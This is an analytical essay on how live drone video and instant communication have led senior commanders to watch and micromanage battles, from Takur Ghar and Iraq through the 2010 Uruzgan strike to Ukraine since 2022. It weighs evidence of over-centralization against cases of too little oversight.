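### Questions that blocked the radio

The most harmful requests for information came in the first minutes after Roberts fell. As each headquarters heard the news, Milani writes, "increasingly frantic calls cluttered the radio net". Callers asked where Roberts was, where the helicopter had landed and which landing zone the team had used.

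The men beside the damaged helicopter could have answered many of these questions, although even their leader did not realize how far they had flown. But they had only one satellite radio, and the channel was very busy. Callers to Berlin had faced a similar queue in 1961, but this time a man was alone among the enemy, and the men's information did not get through in time to speed up the rescue.

These questions were much more reasonable than a request for briefing details, because a headquarters can't send help without knowing where to send it. But each staff asked separately, and together they kept out the people who had the answers. One headquarters could have asked for all of them and shared the replies, but nobody had that job, so divided command made the problem worse.

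Later that day, telephone problems at Task Force SEAL's operations centre, unrelated to the number of callers, prevented the SEALs on the mountainside from sending Bagram the coordinates of their pick-up point. They instead rang their command centre in Virginia, which relayed the message to Bagram and Oman.

### What the viewers thought they saw

Hagenbeck could watch part of the special operations fight, but he was outside its chain of command and did not know what the SEALs were reporting or what anyone was telling the Rangers. "We were just looking at a screen without any audio to it," he said, in remarks that the website G2mil reposted. By mid-May the military was appointing a single commander for American troops in Afghanistan.

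The picture was also poor. The Predator flew more than a mile above the summit, and its night camera detected heat, so people appeared as warm shapes without faces or recognizable uniforms. Milani compares the image to 20/200 eyesight, which means seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 200. Viewers had to work out who each shape was from what they already knew, much of which came from the plan.

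Singer says that during Anaconda, American commanders watched al-Qaeda fighters cross a mountain and took them for Americans, because the original plan put Americans there. He gives no time or unit. Milani describes a similar mistake based on a radio report. Roberts had switched on an infrared strobe, a flashing light visible only through night-vision equipment. A gunship crew reported the light on the summit, with eight to ten people around it. Another American team was due to meet colleagues elsewhere in the valley that night, and officers higher up guessed that the light marked that meeting, but the people around it were enemy fighters closing in on Roberts.

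The men at the damaged helicopter added to the confusion because they had also switched on a strobe, and about as many people stood around it as around Roberts's. When the gunship crew heard over the radio that the team meant to climb up to Roberts, they assumed friendly troops were already near him and were reluctant to fire. Within ten minutes his light had disappeared. Nobody can know whether gunship fire would have saved him.

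Hope also influenced how viewers later interpreted the video. Shortly after six, it showed a man creeping around the bunkers on the summit and attacking one of them, until someone inside apparently shot him. Staff at Task Force SEAL and the 10th Mountain Division believed the man was Roberts, and the deputy commander of Roberts's unit repeated the story at a memorial service before more than a thousand people. Hagenbeck, also relying on the video, said instead that three fighters captured Roberts immediately and executed him, but there was no video of Roberts's first hour and more on the summit.

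The physical evidence ruled out the story told at the memorial service. Roberts had died before five o'clock, and his pistol was still set up as it had been before the mission. The body lying where the attacker fell belonged to an enemy fighter wearing trousers from Roberts's rucksack.

In 2003 Milani could not say who had been inside the bunker. He thought the enemy might have been shooting at each other by mistake, or Chapman might have survived and still been fighting. He revised his account in 2015, after an Air Force review found that Chapman's body had stayed warm on the video for more than 80 minutes, while a dead enemy fighter's had cooled much faster. The angles of Chapman's wounds also suggested that he died later than his team had believed. Milani now thinks Chapman was probably alive and fighting after the others left.

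If so, the staffs watching live mistook an enemy fighter for Roberts, and mistook the American shooting at him for an enemy. Milani traces no order to this mistake, and the harm he describes is that it misled Roberts's family and friends. The mistake could easily have done more harm. Defense Media Network reports that a Predator with two Hellfire missiles had been over the mountain since before the SEALs returned. Anyone who fired one to help "Roberts" would probably have been firing at Chapman.

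## Drone video and the "tactical general", from Iraq to recent strikes

Very few drones were over Takur Ghar in 2002, and the staffs who followed that fight had to share the drones' video. A single drone supported the US Army's V Corps when it invaded Iraq a year later. Within a few years the corps had about 700, according to Singer. He argued in 2009 that generals were using the new video to make decisions once left to captains, and he called a general who did this a "tactical general".

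### Singer's argument

Singer's main example is a four-star general who told him, proudly and unprompted, about spending two hours watching Predator video of a compound. The general saw two insurgent leaders go in, and then other armed men coming and going. He decided the compound was a legitimate target and that any civilians inside must have known what the fighters were using it for. He ordered the strike and then chose the size of the bomb.

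Singer also heard from people who had been micromanaged. A battalion commander in Iraq described four generals, with twelve stars between them, telling him where to position his units during a battle. A special operations captain was hunting an escaped insurgent when a brigadier general, four levels above him and watching video in Baghdad, radioed to tell him where to put individual soldiers. A Marine in Afghanistan seized a town 50 miles away on one senior commander's orders, although a second had told him to seize only the road outside it and a third had forbidden him to do more than patrol within five miles of his base.

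Singer attributes part of this to what he calls the "Super Bowl" effect. Generals have prepared for battle all their lives, often remember their years in the field as the best of their careers, and do not want to miss the fighting. Drones also confuse the chain of command. An aircraft over Iraq might take off from a base in the Persian Gulf while its crew sat in Nevada, and an Air Force colonel told Singer that the commander at each place "thinks he's in control of you". Waiting for approval also causes delays. Another Air Force officer had information that could have saved lives, but it sat in someone's email queue for six hours.

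The longer-term worry is that junior officers will never learn to make decisions. A former Predator squadron commander accepted that a general with four big screens might know more than the lieutenant on the ground, and might save the day. But he said the lieutenant would come to think the people in the rear were smarter, and would one day become a colonel or general with no experience making decisions. *The Rise of the Tactical General* (Singer, 2009) adds that people in the services are afraid to discuss the problem because it could hurt their careers.

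Singer does not want generals to ignore the video. He accepts that they know their own intentions best and can quickly revise a plan when circumstances change. His model is George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff in the Second World War. Marshall could have instructed distant officers by radio and teletype, but he instead set broad goals and kept plans simple enough for a lieutenant to carry out.

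### What the interviews can support

Singer does not name the four-star general, and his endnotes give no source for the battalion commander. The story of the brigadier general is easier to check because the endnote names Singer's interviewee, Andrew Exum. Anonymity was reasonable if people feared for their careers, but it means no one can find out which battle a story describes or ask another witness.

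The four-star general's story is good evidence of what he did, since he was describing his own conduct and saw nothing to hide. The subordinates' stories are good evidence that they received detailed orders from far above and resented them, but much weaker evidence that the orders did harm, because someone in a firefight often cannot see the reason for an order. Singer also mostly leaves out what happened next, including whom the general's bomb killed and whether the battalion fought worse from the positions the generals chose.

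The interviews therefore make it very likely that some generals in Iraq and Afghanistan micromanaged through live video feeds. They do not show how many did so or whether the results were worse, so they do not establish that command was over-centralized. Singer writes that "examples run rampant", but a handful of interviews is too few to support that claim.

Singer's worry about inexperienced officers is a prediction, and the same wars let many junior leaders make more decisions. Breaking Defense's *Let Leaders Off The Electronic Leash* mentions young leaders who called in air support and negotiated with village elders. Singer notes that a 20-year-old corporal can now call in air strikes that a 40-year-old colonel would once have directed.

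### General Franks and the tracking map

Singer's best-known example with a published source comes from the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Franks, still the theatre commander, could follow the war on a large electronic map that showed every American unit and the Iraqi units facing them. According to Singer, Franks saw no Iraqi units near parts of V Corps, concluded that the Americans there were idle, and berated the commander of his land forces. Those American units were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against the Saddam Fedayeen, paramilitaries who moved in groups too small to appear on the map.

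Singer cites *Cobra II*, a history of the invasion by the journalist Michael Gordon and the retired Marine general Bernard Trainor. *U.S. generals divided as war began* (Gordon and Trainor, 2006), a newspaper article adapted from the book, describes the same quarrel without mentioning the map. On 28 March Lieutenant General David McKiernan, the land commander, decided to halt the march on Baghdad for several days so that his troops could deal with the Fedayeen, who were attacking supply lines. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded V Corps, had just told reporters that this was not quite the enemy the Army had prepared for, and Franks threatened to dismiss him.

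On 31 March Franks flew to McKiernan's headquarters in Kuwait. He complained that only the British and the special operations forces had been fighting, and he doubted that the 3rd Infantry Division had been in a serious tank battle. He was also annoyed that nobody had destroyed two Iraqi divisions, which the Marines considered badly weakened and far from their route.

The map may well have encouraged Franks, but he had other reasons to be impatient. His plan depended on speed, and he had told the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that Baghdad would fall within a few weeks. He also knew about the Fedayeen, since Wallace's remarks about them had caused the row, but he and Rumsfeld thought they did not matter much. A map showing every Fedayeen team might not have changed his mind about how dangerous they were.

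This was hardly micromanagement either. Franks told his immediate subordinate to hurry, which is normal for a theatre commander, and he did it face to face. He did not move a company or choose a road. There is also little sign that the rebuke damaged the advance, since American forces were closing in on Baghdad by 2 April.

His low opinion of the Fedayeen was a more serious mistake. The Marine Corps' official history, *U.S. Marines in Iraq, 2003*, lists them among the enemy in one of the fiercest engagements of the war, on 3 April. After an earlier battle, Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Apodaca, a Marine intelligence officer, warned that they would keep attacking after Baghdad fell unless American troops pursued them in force. Rumsfeld and Franks nevertheless cancelled the deployment of another 16,000 soldiers, which several senior officers later called a major mistake.

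Commanders at headquarters had some reason to trust their screens. MIT Technology Review reports that the tracking system showed them where friendly units were, and that the headquarters in Qatar and Kuwait had impressive digital links. Troops at the front complained of "terrible situational awareness". When information is that uneven, a general can easily believe that he sees the battle better than the people fighting it, and he may be right about where friendly units are.

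### Why a general might want to look for himself

Singer's four-star general expected to answer for the strike if it killed civilians, so he wanted to be sure it went the way he intended. The United Nations attributed 596 civilian casualties in Afghanistan in 2009 to NATO and Afghan government forces, and air strikes caused 61 per cent of them. The general's argument is serious because one bad strike could turn a province against the Americans and oblige their commander to apologize to the Afghan president, and a captain is unlikely to have to weigh those consequences.

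The general also had time to watch for two hours, and nothing in the story suggests that American soldiers were in danger while he did. Under Hill and Niemi's criteria, a higher echelon would be better placed to make such a decision, because a mistake would be serious and speed mattered little. Even the size of the bomb affects how many neighbours die, though a weapons specialist could probably have chosen it better.

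His reasoning about the civilians is more troubling. Silent video from above cannot show whether the people in a house are free to leave, and knowing there are fighters in the next room does not make someone a fighter. After two hours of careful watching, he had a good idea of who was carrying weapons but knew much less about everyone else.

By 2010, American procedures in Afghanistan required different levels of command to approve different kinds of strike. Troops needed clearance from the air operations centre in Qatar to kill a listed Taliban leader who posed no immediate threat, but the commander on the ground could order a strike himself if enemy fighters were about to attack. The rule is sensible as long as that commander can tell whether an attack is coming.

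### The convoy in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team and its Afghan allies were waiting to search Khod, a village in Uruzgan province in central Afghanistan. An aircraft's crew spotted vehicles a few kilometres to the north, and soon there were three, carrying more than thirty people. The passengers were civilians, mostly from the Hazara minority, travelling together for safety. Some were going to look for work in Iran, and others were students, shopkeepers, and parents taking children to see relatives.

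Many Americans watched them, and the watching went on for more than four hours, according to *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011). The fullest account is *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory, who worked through the files of the official investigation.

| Who | Where | Saw the vehicles | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator crew | Nevada | On video | Described them to the team by radio |
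| Video analysts | Florida | On video | Sent typed messages to the crew |
| The team's headquarters | Kandahar | On video | Could question or stop a strike |
| The next headquarters up | Bagram | On video | Pressed Kandahar for a strike |
| Helicopter crews | Nearby base, then overhead | Only when they attacked | Fired the missiles and rockets |
| Ground commander, an Army captain | Khod | No | Ordered the strike |

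The Predator crew expected an attack and saw almost everything as a sign of one. When the passengers stopped for the dawn prayer, a crew member said that this was what the Taliban did. The analysts reported one child, then two. The crew's camera operator objected angrily, and the pilot told the team on the ground about "two possible children".

The headquarters in Kandahar showed the video on a giant screen. The officer on duty had been in the job for three weeks, and his own commander considered him "barely adequate". All three more senior officers were asleep. He acknowledged each report from the ground commander, asked no questions, and saw no reason to wake anyone. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, called this "a pretty passive kind of watching".

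At about 6.50, two jets flew over the convoy, and it turned west, away from Khod. The ground commander suspected that it was circling round to attack him from the side. The analysts in Florida disagreed, and at 7.10 they sent the Predator crew a message that the vehicles seemed to be leaving. A second message added that they were too far from the Americans to be outflanking them. The pilot never passed this on to the ground commander, though it might have stopped him from ordering the strike. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011), he ordered it partly on the analysis of the civilian contractor who supervised the analysts.

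An Air Force inquiry later defended the pilot on the grounds that he had reported positions and rightly left the ground commander to interpret them. But the ground commander did not know that the people studying the video disagreed with him, which weakens that defence.

### A telephone call from Bagram

Staff in Kandahar became more active after the shift changed at 7.35. The new duty officer saw that the vehicles were moving away and fetched the unit's lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan had someone measure the distance to Khod, which was 12.8 kilometres. He saw no hostile act or intent in the video. He reasoned that because the picture was so poor, anyone the analysts could recognize as a child must be quite young.

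Meanwhile Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the headquarters that oversaw Kandahar, walked into his operations centre at Bagram and asked, "Have we dropped?" His deputy, who had served in the area, thought the ground commander was right to wait until he could see the vehicles. Benton disagreed, and at 8.20 telephoned Kandahar and had its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Petit, brought to the phone. Benton gave no direct order, but Petit understood that Benton wanted him to attack.

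Benton believed the convoy was getting closer to Khod. He had not looked at a map, and he had missed the symbol in the corner of the video that showed which way the vehicles were going. When the investigators pointed this out, he said distance did not matter to him.

Petit relaxed once he heard how far away the vehicles were. Cowan advised against a strike, and another unit at Kandahar offered helicopters to stop the convoy and search it. Petit and his staff agreed.

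The ground commander knew nothing about it. He had intercepted radio messages about fighters gathering, he could hear shooting at a distant checkpoint, and his men reported women and children leaving nearby villages, which often happened before an attack. He thought the convoy could reach him within twenty minutes, but the helicopter crews later estimated two or three hours. At 8.43 his air controller cleared them to fire. By then the vehicles were about 15 kilometres from Khod, nearly three times as far away as when the Americans first saw them. The strike killed up to 23 people and wounded 12. The crews stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that women and children were present.

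The staff in Kandahar could not easily have reached the ground commander at the last moment. They would have had to type a message to the Predator crew in Nevada, who would radio the team's air controller, who would ask the commander to switch on his satellite phone. The commander insisted that he had reported his intention to attack at least thirteen minutes beforehand, but the duty officer insisted that Kandahar would have stopped him if he had. The investigators could not settle this because the records they received of his reports ended at 6.50.

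### Whom the investigation blamed

McHale severely criticized the Predator crew and also faulted the headquarters for doing too little. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) describes "poorly functioning" command posts that failed to give the ground commander evidence that the vehicles were harmless. The ground commander had waited for hours, but McHale thought others had wasted that time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, formally reprimanded four officers, including battalion and brigade leaders.

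The ground commander also wanted more oversight. He told the investigators that on his previous tour, the duty officer would have phoned him and talked through the situation. If someone at Kandahar had done the same at any time after seven, telling him how far away the convoy was and mentioning the analysts' doubts, he would very probably have held off. Uruzgan is therefore strong evidence for Lamb's thesis that too little supervision does more damage than too much.

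It also includes an officer who closely fits Singer's description. Benton glanced at a live feed, misread it, and urged a subordinate to kill the people on the screen. His call did not cause the strike, since the ground commander never heard about it. The call even did some good, because nobody had thought to wake Petit before then. But if Benton could have spoken to the helicopter crews directly, he would probably have ordered the same attack.

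Benton had the same video as Petit's staff in Kandahar. The staff made a better decision because they measured the distance and asked a lawyer, which Benton could also have done. Watching longer would not have helped him much. In August 2021 American forces followed a car around Kabul for eight hours, then killed ten civilians in a drone strike. *Fact Sheet Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021), an official summary, blames mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of fitting new evidence to what one already believes.

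### McChrystal's "eyes on, hands off"

McChrystal had thought about this problem before he went to Afghanistan. From 2003 to 2008 he led the special operations command that hunted al-Qaeda in Iraq, and he describes his methods in *Team of Teams*, a 2015 book with three co-authors. Subordinates used to wake him at night to approve strikes. He admits this made him feel important, but he came to doubt that he was adding anything, because he usually knew only what they had just told him.

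He therefore let people further down approve more operations, while he kept watching. In a daily video conference, which eventually drew thousands of people from military units and government agencies, participants shared what they knew and he could ask questions. He called the approach "eyes on, hands off". He had expected faster decisions of slightly lower quality, but says that the quality went up too.

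McChrystal later advised companies on leadership, so he has an interest in the story. He also had no similar force under tighter control to compare with his own. But his reason for delegating is convincing. A superior who relies entirely on a subordinate's summary adds only delay, unless he asks about something the summary leaves out.

The night officer at Kandahar also did not intervene, but the information on his screens never reached the man making the decision. In McChrystal's system, information was supposed to travel down and sideways as well as up. In Afghanistan he also relied on general rules, including a 2009 directive that restricted air strikes in order to protect civilians. McHale credited McChrystal's guidance for the ground commander's initial patience, but concluded that the strike violated the intent of the directive even though it complied with the rules of engagement. A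 general can use rules to influence many decisions he has no time to watch, but the person applying them still needs to know the facts of the situation.

### Milley's complaint

In 2017 General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, told a conference that "we micromanage and overly specify everything the subordinate has to do". He said the Army preached mission command but often did not practise it. Breaking Defense reports that he thought this habit would lose battles against a strong enemy such as Russia or China. Such an enemy could jam American radios, or trace their signals and shell the headquarters that sent them. Junior officers would then have to make decisions alone, even if they had never practised doing so.

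Milley wanted officers to disobey a specific order when that was the only way to achieve its purpose. If an officer has orders to destroy the enemy on one hill and finds them on the next, he should attack the next hill without calling back for permission.

This is good evidence that the habit was widespread, since it comes from the head of the Army. But Milley was talking about the Army's whole daily routine, including a lot of paperwork and training, and he didn't say how many generals directed platoons by video. A teacher at the Army War College told the same reporter a story closer to Singer's, about a four-star general he had known who asked for a platoon's radio frequency while watching it on Predator video. He had also known a commander who set limits and told his subordinates to work out the rest. The teacher attributed the difference mostly to personality, which is plausible, since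 both men had similar technology.

Milley's own remedy may not have encouraged much initiative. He said a subordinate who succeeds should get a medal, and "if they fail, you fire them". He later conceded that people could learn from failures in less important matters. But if an officer expects to be fired for a mistake in battle, both he and his general have a strong reason to want him to call before acting.

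### Leaders watching live in 2025 and 2026

By the 2020s political leaders could watch operations as easily as generals could. In June 2025 the White House published photographs of President Donald Trump in the Situation Room during the American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites. He had ordered the attack, but the photographs do not show whether he gave further orders.

On 2 September 2025, American forces struck a boat in the Caribbean that the administration said was carrying drugs. Two men survived the first strike, and a later one killed them. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that he had watched the attack live. That December he said that he had gone to another meeting after the first strike, and that Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, had decided to sink the boat. The White House also said that Bradley had acted within his authority. Hegseth had an obvious interest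 in this version, because critics were asking whether killing the survivors was lawful. If it is accurate, the problem was that Hegseth stopped watching before the decision that most needed a second opinion, not that he micromanaged.

On 3 January 2026, American commandos captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Trump ordered the operation (Kinnard and Price, 2026, *More than 150 U.S. military aircraft were used in the operation*). He followed it from a draped-off room at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida home (Liptak, Khurshudyan and colleagues, 2026, *Inside the operation*). One of the screens showed live posts from the social network X. Hegseth was in the room with him, along with the secretary of state, the director of the CIA and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, according to eNCA's *Pets, planes and a 'fortress'*.

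Trump said watching the raid was like watching a television show. Liptak and colleagues write that he "watched and listened", and there is no good evidence that he told the soldiers what to do. The Boston Globe's *Inside the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026) reports that they had rehearsed repeatedly on a model of Maduro's safe house, so they had little need of instructions. By Trump's account, they broke through its steel doors in seconds, too quickly for anyone in Florida to choose the soldiers' next move. He could still have called off the raid, but that would have been a president's decision with or without the video.

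## Ukraine since 2022: small drones in every command post

In Ukraine, which Russia invaded on a large scale in February 2022, a battalion commander can watch live video of soldiers in action all day, something that was a special event for the people at Mar-a-Lago. The German broadcaster DW visited one such commander north of Kharkiv, who follows his sector on monitors in the basement of an abandoned building a few kilometres from the front.

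Cheap drones and good internet links give him this view. Early in 2022, Ukrainian crews flew small consumer Mavic drones and sometimes carried the footage to a computer by hand on memory cards, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*. Starlink satellite terminals now stream the video live. Operators also plot Russian positions on digital maps that other units can see.

*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes an underground command post where software marked drone video with green frames for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange when it was hard to tell. When a red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a tree line, a duty officer logged his coordinates. The Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy reports that another Ukrainian platform, Vezha, lets users choose live feeds by unit, place and mission, so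 an officer with access can watch the feed of a drone crew he has never met.

The same drones have thinned out the front line. Euromaidan Press reports that one brigade near Kostiantynivka holds a stretch with one or two positions where it once had two battalions per kilometre. Two or three soldiers sit in each dugout, and drones watch the ground continuously. The brigade's commander said men could reach some dugouts safely only "one time in a hundred".

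This makes it harder to say which decisions normally belong to a subordinate. A platoon leader who cannot walk between his dugouts may see less of his platoon than the battalion headquarters does. When the headquarters warns two isolated men that Russians are coming up behind them, often nobody nearer could have done so.

### Two villages in June 2023

*Stormbreak* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023), a study for the London defence institute RUSI, reconstructs one assault from the start of Ukraine's failed counter-offensive. It draws on participants' accounts, captured Russian documents and unpublished video.

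A Russian company held Novodarivka, a ruined village behind minefields. On the evening of 3 June, the Ukrainian command group debated whether recent rain had made the ground too soft, and decided to attack anyway. The next morning the Ukrainians blasted two lanes through the mines, each six metres wide.

Two tanks led the first company down the eastern lane. Several of the armoured trucks behind them got stuck, the others could not pass, and two Russian tanks knocked out the vehicles one after another. About a platoon of infantry reached the village, too few to capture it. The Ukrainians then sent a second company down the western lane, partly to reinforce those men. Staff in the command post saw two more Russian tanks come out on drone video, and artillery fired to disrupt them. The second company's column sped up and strayed from the cleared lane, and mines disabled every vehicle.

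The video gave the command post a warning but little time to act on it. The most questionable decision, to attack over soft ground, came the night before and had nothing to do with live feeds. Sending the second company is easier to defend, because the platoon in the village might otherwise have been destroyed.

The attack recovered partly because of local knowledge. A platoon to the west noticed that the Russians had moved and could no longer see into a fold in the ground. Thick foliage also hid the fold from above. The platoon followed it to the western end of the village and, after fierce fighting, drove the Russians back from the crossroads.

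The next attack, on a Russian company's position in front of the village of Rivnopil, went much better. Two borrowed tanks fired from the front while artillery laid smoke, as if to hide advancing infantry. More troops threatened the Russians from the east. When the defenders moved to meet them, another platoon rushed in from the west. Ukrainian losses were light, whereas at Novodarivka the Ukrainians had lost two companies' worth of equipment.

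Smoke was useful at Rivnopil, but only 3 per cent of Ukrainian artillery missions were smoke missions, because smoke also blocks the view from the drones that headquarters use to run the battle. Watling and Reynolds found that commanders persistently chose to keep their own view rather than hide their soldiers. They think the choice is understandable, since a headquarters that can see the fight can bring down artillery quickly, but they also attribute it to brigades that did not trust junior commanders to fight without direction. The figure is rare evidence that soldiers went without protection so that their superiors could watch, though it does not show how many lives extra smoke would have saved.

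### What headquarters gain from watching

By 2025 the practice had spread to every level. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, calls constant observation at all echelons the "single most transformative element" of the war. This observation lets artillery hit moving troops and helps commanders plan their own movements. Drones can also relay radio messages and mark targets with a laser for guided shells.

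The most successful Ukrainian assault units he studied spend days watching a sector, cutting its supply routes and destroying its defences before any infantry move. Officers told him that losses are 5 to 10 per cent of the force in successful attacks of this kind, compared with up to 50 per cent in unsuccessful attacks by other methods. The comparison is biased towards the method because it sets successes against failures, and the figures come from only two commanders. The commanders also described a more convincing advantage, that they can stop the operation at any phase if conditions turn bad. A commander can only do that if he can see that the preparation has failed.

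Video and radio can also keep isolated men fighting. In January 2025 Édouard Maurin's volunteer platoon was defending a tree line near Kotlyne, west of Pokrovsk. In *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine*, Maurin (2026) recalls that eight of its men entered a large open trench where other companies had already suffered heavy losses. All eight were out of action within a day, and the next four lasted less than ten minutes.

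A few hundred metres away, six riflemen in two hidden holes held out for ten days. They had two radios, and a drone brought them ammunition and water. Maurin mainly credits digging and camouflage, but six men under attack could hardly have fetched their own supplies. He does not say who sent four more men into the trench after the first eight, or what that person could see.

### The "helpers" near Huliaipole

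The most detailed complaint comes from Dmytro Hlushchenko, who commanded a battalion of the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade near Huliaipole, in south-eastern Ukraine, in 2025. In the 2026 interview *«Помагатори»* (roughly "The Helpers"), he describes officers whom higher headquarters send to a brigade or battalion when the fighting gets worse.

The officers at his own command post caused no trouble, but those at the brigade insulted the commander in front of his men and took over the battle. He carried out their orders even though he would still have to answer for the results. Hlushchenko says such officers usually have no combat experience and have learned about war from monitors and video streams. When he told them he had 100 infantrymen left for 14 kilometres of front, they told him to redistribute his forces and retake the positions he had lost. He thought half the points they wanted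 to hold were worthless.

They also interfered with his radios. Each company and the mortar battery had its own channel, with another for general warnings and two in reserve. The helpers wanted the whole battalion on one channel so that they could listen to individual positions. Hlushchenko resisted for about a week and mostly succeeded. Meanwhile, his signallers had to keep moving relay equipment while the enemy hunted them, and some died. In van Creveld's description of Vietnam, each general wanted the captain to switch to the general's frequency, but the captain's men would have kept their own.

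This is one angry officer's account, and the helpers have not given theirs. But he is more believable because he cleared the helpers he had worked with and is specific about the radios. If he is right, this was a clear case of over-centralization, because the single channel made it harder for companies to talk to their own men and its only benefit was that visitors could hear more.

### How Russian headquarters steer their infantry

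Russian commanders direct individual soldiers even more closely. Watling describes how they send men towards Ukrainian positions in groups of two to five, under sheets that hide their body heat. A command post follows each group by drone and directs it to its assigned hiding place over radios the men wear round their necks.

Such guidance is probably better than none for a badly trained soldier who can see little of what is around him. Watling finds that Russian attacks have become more effective at inflicting casualties. But he also thinks Russia gets far less than it should from the forces it uses, because it gives its infantry little training or support and wastes their lives. Few survive long enough to gain the experience they would need to manage without guidance.

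Russian commanders also use the drones to enforce obedience. Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops use drones as shepherds for infantry on Pokrovsk front* reports that commanders do not believe soldiers who say they are wounded, and send them forward anyway. In one intercepted exchange, the reply to such a soldier was "Don't tell me, go forward!" A Ukrainian serviceman quoted in the article says the Russians "can't do anything" without drone support because their infantry is so poor. He may be exaggerating, since he is describing an enemy, but Watling's account of Russian infantry training makes his claim plausible.

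Fog and strong wind ground many of the drones and loosen this control, but Russian commanders like to attack in bad weather because it blinds the Ukrainians too. Some Russian infantry have begun to carry their own drones, according to Trench Art's *Russian Infantry Are Now Carrying Their Own Drones Into Combat* (2025). A battalion or brigade normally controls the small surveillance drones and passes on what it sees, so infantry with their own drones can see directly what they used to learn second-hand.

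### How the enemy finds a headquarters

About 18 months into the war, Jan Kallberg argued in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that micromanagement had become "punishable by death" because the constant radio and network traffic it creates lets the enemy find command posts and destroy them with artillery or missiles. He cited a count of confirmed Russian deaths that included six generals, 72 colonels and 176 lieutenant colonels.

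Kallberg is right about the danger, but the count does not show that these men died because they micromanaged. Even a headquarters that leaves its companies alone has to talk to its artillery and supply units. Commanders on both sides still use live video and instant communication, three years after he declared the age of such commanders over. They have moved underground and spread out their antennas, and some use cable.

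Some of the danger has moved to the drone crews. A surveillance team's equipment can weigh 1.5 tonnes, so the team cannot leave quickly once the enemy has picked up its signals. Russia's specialized Rubicon drone units now concentrate on Ukrainian drone control centres, according to CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*. Destroying a centre kills skilled people, and the headquarters that relied on them loses its view of the battlefield.

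The enemy may also hear a commander's orders. Watling and Reynolds's *Meatgrinder* (2023) reports that Russian specialists were apparently decrypting, in real time, the Motorola radios that Ukrainian units widely used. An officer who told a position by radio exactly where to move could have been telling the Russians as well. Ukrainian units also intercept video from Russian drones, which shows them what the Russians are about to attack.

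Ukraine has tried to reduce voice traffic. *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (Mukhina, 2026) describes an app that lets one operator send targets to drone crews from a tablet without using the radio. This may make the crews harder to overhear, but it puts even more of the work in one person's hands.

### When jamming cuts the link

Both armies jam each other's drones and radios. A Ukrainian soldier told UNITED24 Media, in *Drones Make War Deadlier*, that one Russian system finds the frequency a drone is using and fills it with noise, so the pilot's screen suddenly goes blank.

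Jamming also interferes with the side that uses it, so it gave Ukrainian commanders the same choice as smoke did. Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024) found in *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23* that commanders often limited the jamming that protected their troops because it disrupted their own drone video and communications. This left Russian drones free to find those troops and direct fire at them. Russian units handled the problem better by changing frequencies every 24 hours and timing their jamming to fit their movements. Russian companies also had their own jammers, while Ukrainian brigades kept control of most of theirs.

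In Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*, Roger McDermott warns that "technologically enabled micromanagement" leaves a force paralysed when its network goes down. Like General Milley, he worries about junior officers who lose their link without ever having practised deciding alone.

His main evidence is more than a century old. In August 1915 an order to stay forward reached the Russian regimental commander Aleksandr Svechin hours after he had begun to withdraw, and he was then reprimanded for disobeying it. His division commander privately approved of the withdrawal and had sent the reprimand largely to protect the headquarters. Later that month, with communications disrupted, Svechin's battalion commanders carried out a night withdrawal so well that he mostly watched. This shows what capable subordinates can do without a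 link, but it is little help in judging how often Ukrainian units freeze when they lose one. The best evidence that some troops would freeze is the report of Russian infantry who can do nothing without their drones.

### Bad habits and too few trained officers

Hardly anyone in these accounts wants fewer drones. Hlushchenko blames a culture of blind obedience, which he says superiors had actively promoted for a year and a half. The interview's subtitle links that culture to General Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief. McDermott also blames how armies command rather than their equipment.

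Watling and Reynolds put more weight on a shortage of trained people. Ukraine's army grew so fast, and lost so many experienced soldiers, that many companies and platoons lack leaders who know how to run an attack. The leaders they do have refer decisions up to more experienced officers. A brigade headquarters may then have to manage several company fights at once, answering their questions one at a time. Brigades are also short of trained staff. During the 2023 offensive they tended to run separate company attacks instead of one coordinated operation, and no attack was larger than a battalion.

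It may be sensible for the brigade to make decisions for a lieutenant who has had only a few weeks' training, even though he then gets no practice in making them.

Near Huliaipole, the visitors overruled a brigade commander and tried to rearrange a battalion's working radio network. The habits of higher headquarters seem to be the main cause, and inexperience cannot explain what happened. Live feeds probably made those habits worse by persuading staff officers that they knew the front, but an officer who wanted to hear every dugout could have made the same demand with only an ordinary radio.

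The army's leaders have acknowledged parts of both problems. In September 2026 Mykhailo Drapatyi, now commander-in-chief, cancelled more than 30 outdated General Staff orders, many dating from the trench fighting of 2016 to 2020 (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top commander scrapped more than 30 obsolete General Staff orders*). In December the General Staff admitted that many officers had learned to command only during the war (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's army admits many officers learned to command only at war*). It began a review in which subordinates rate their commanders anonymously. Commanders who do badly get extra training and may lose their posts if they do not improve. The review might easily miss the helpers, who gave orders at Huliaipole without being anyone's commander.

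## What companies show about communication and central control

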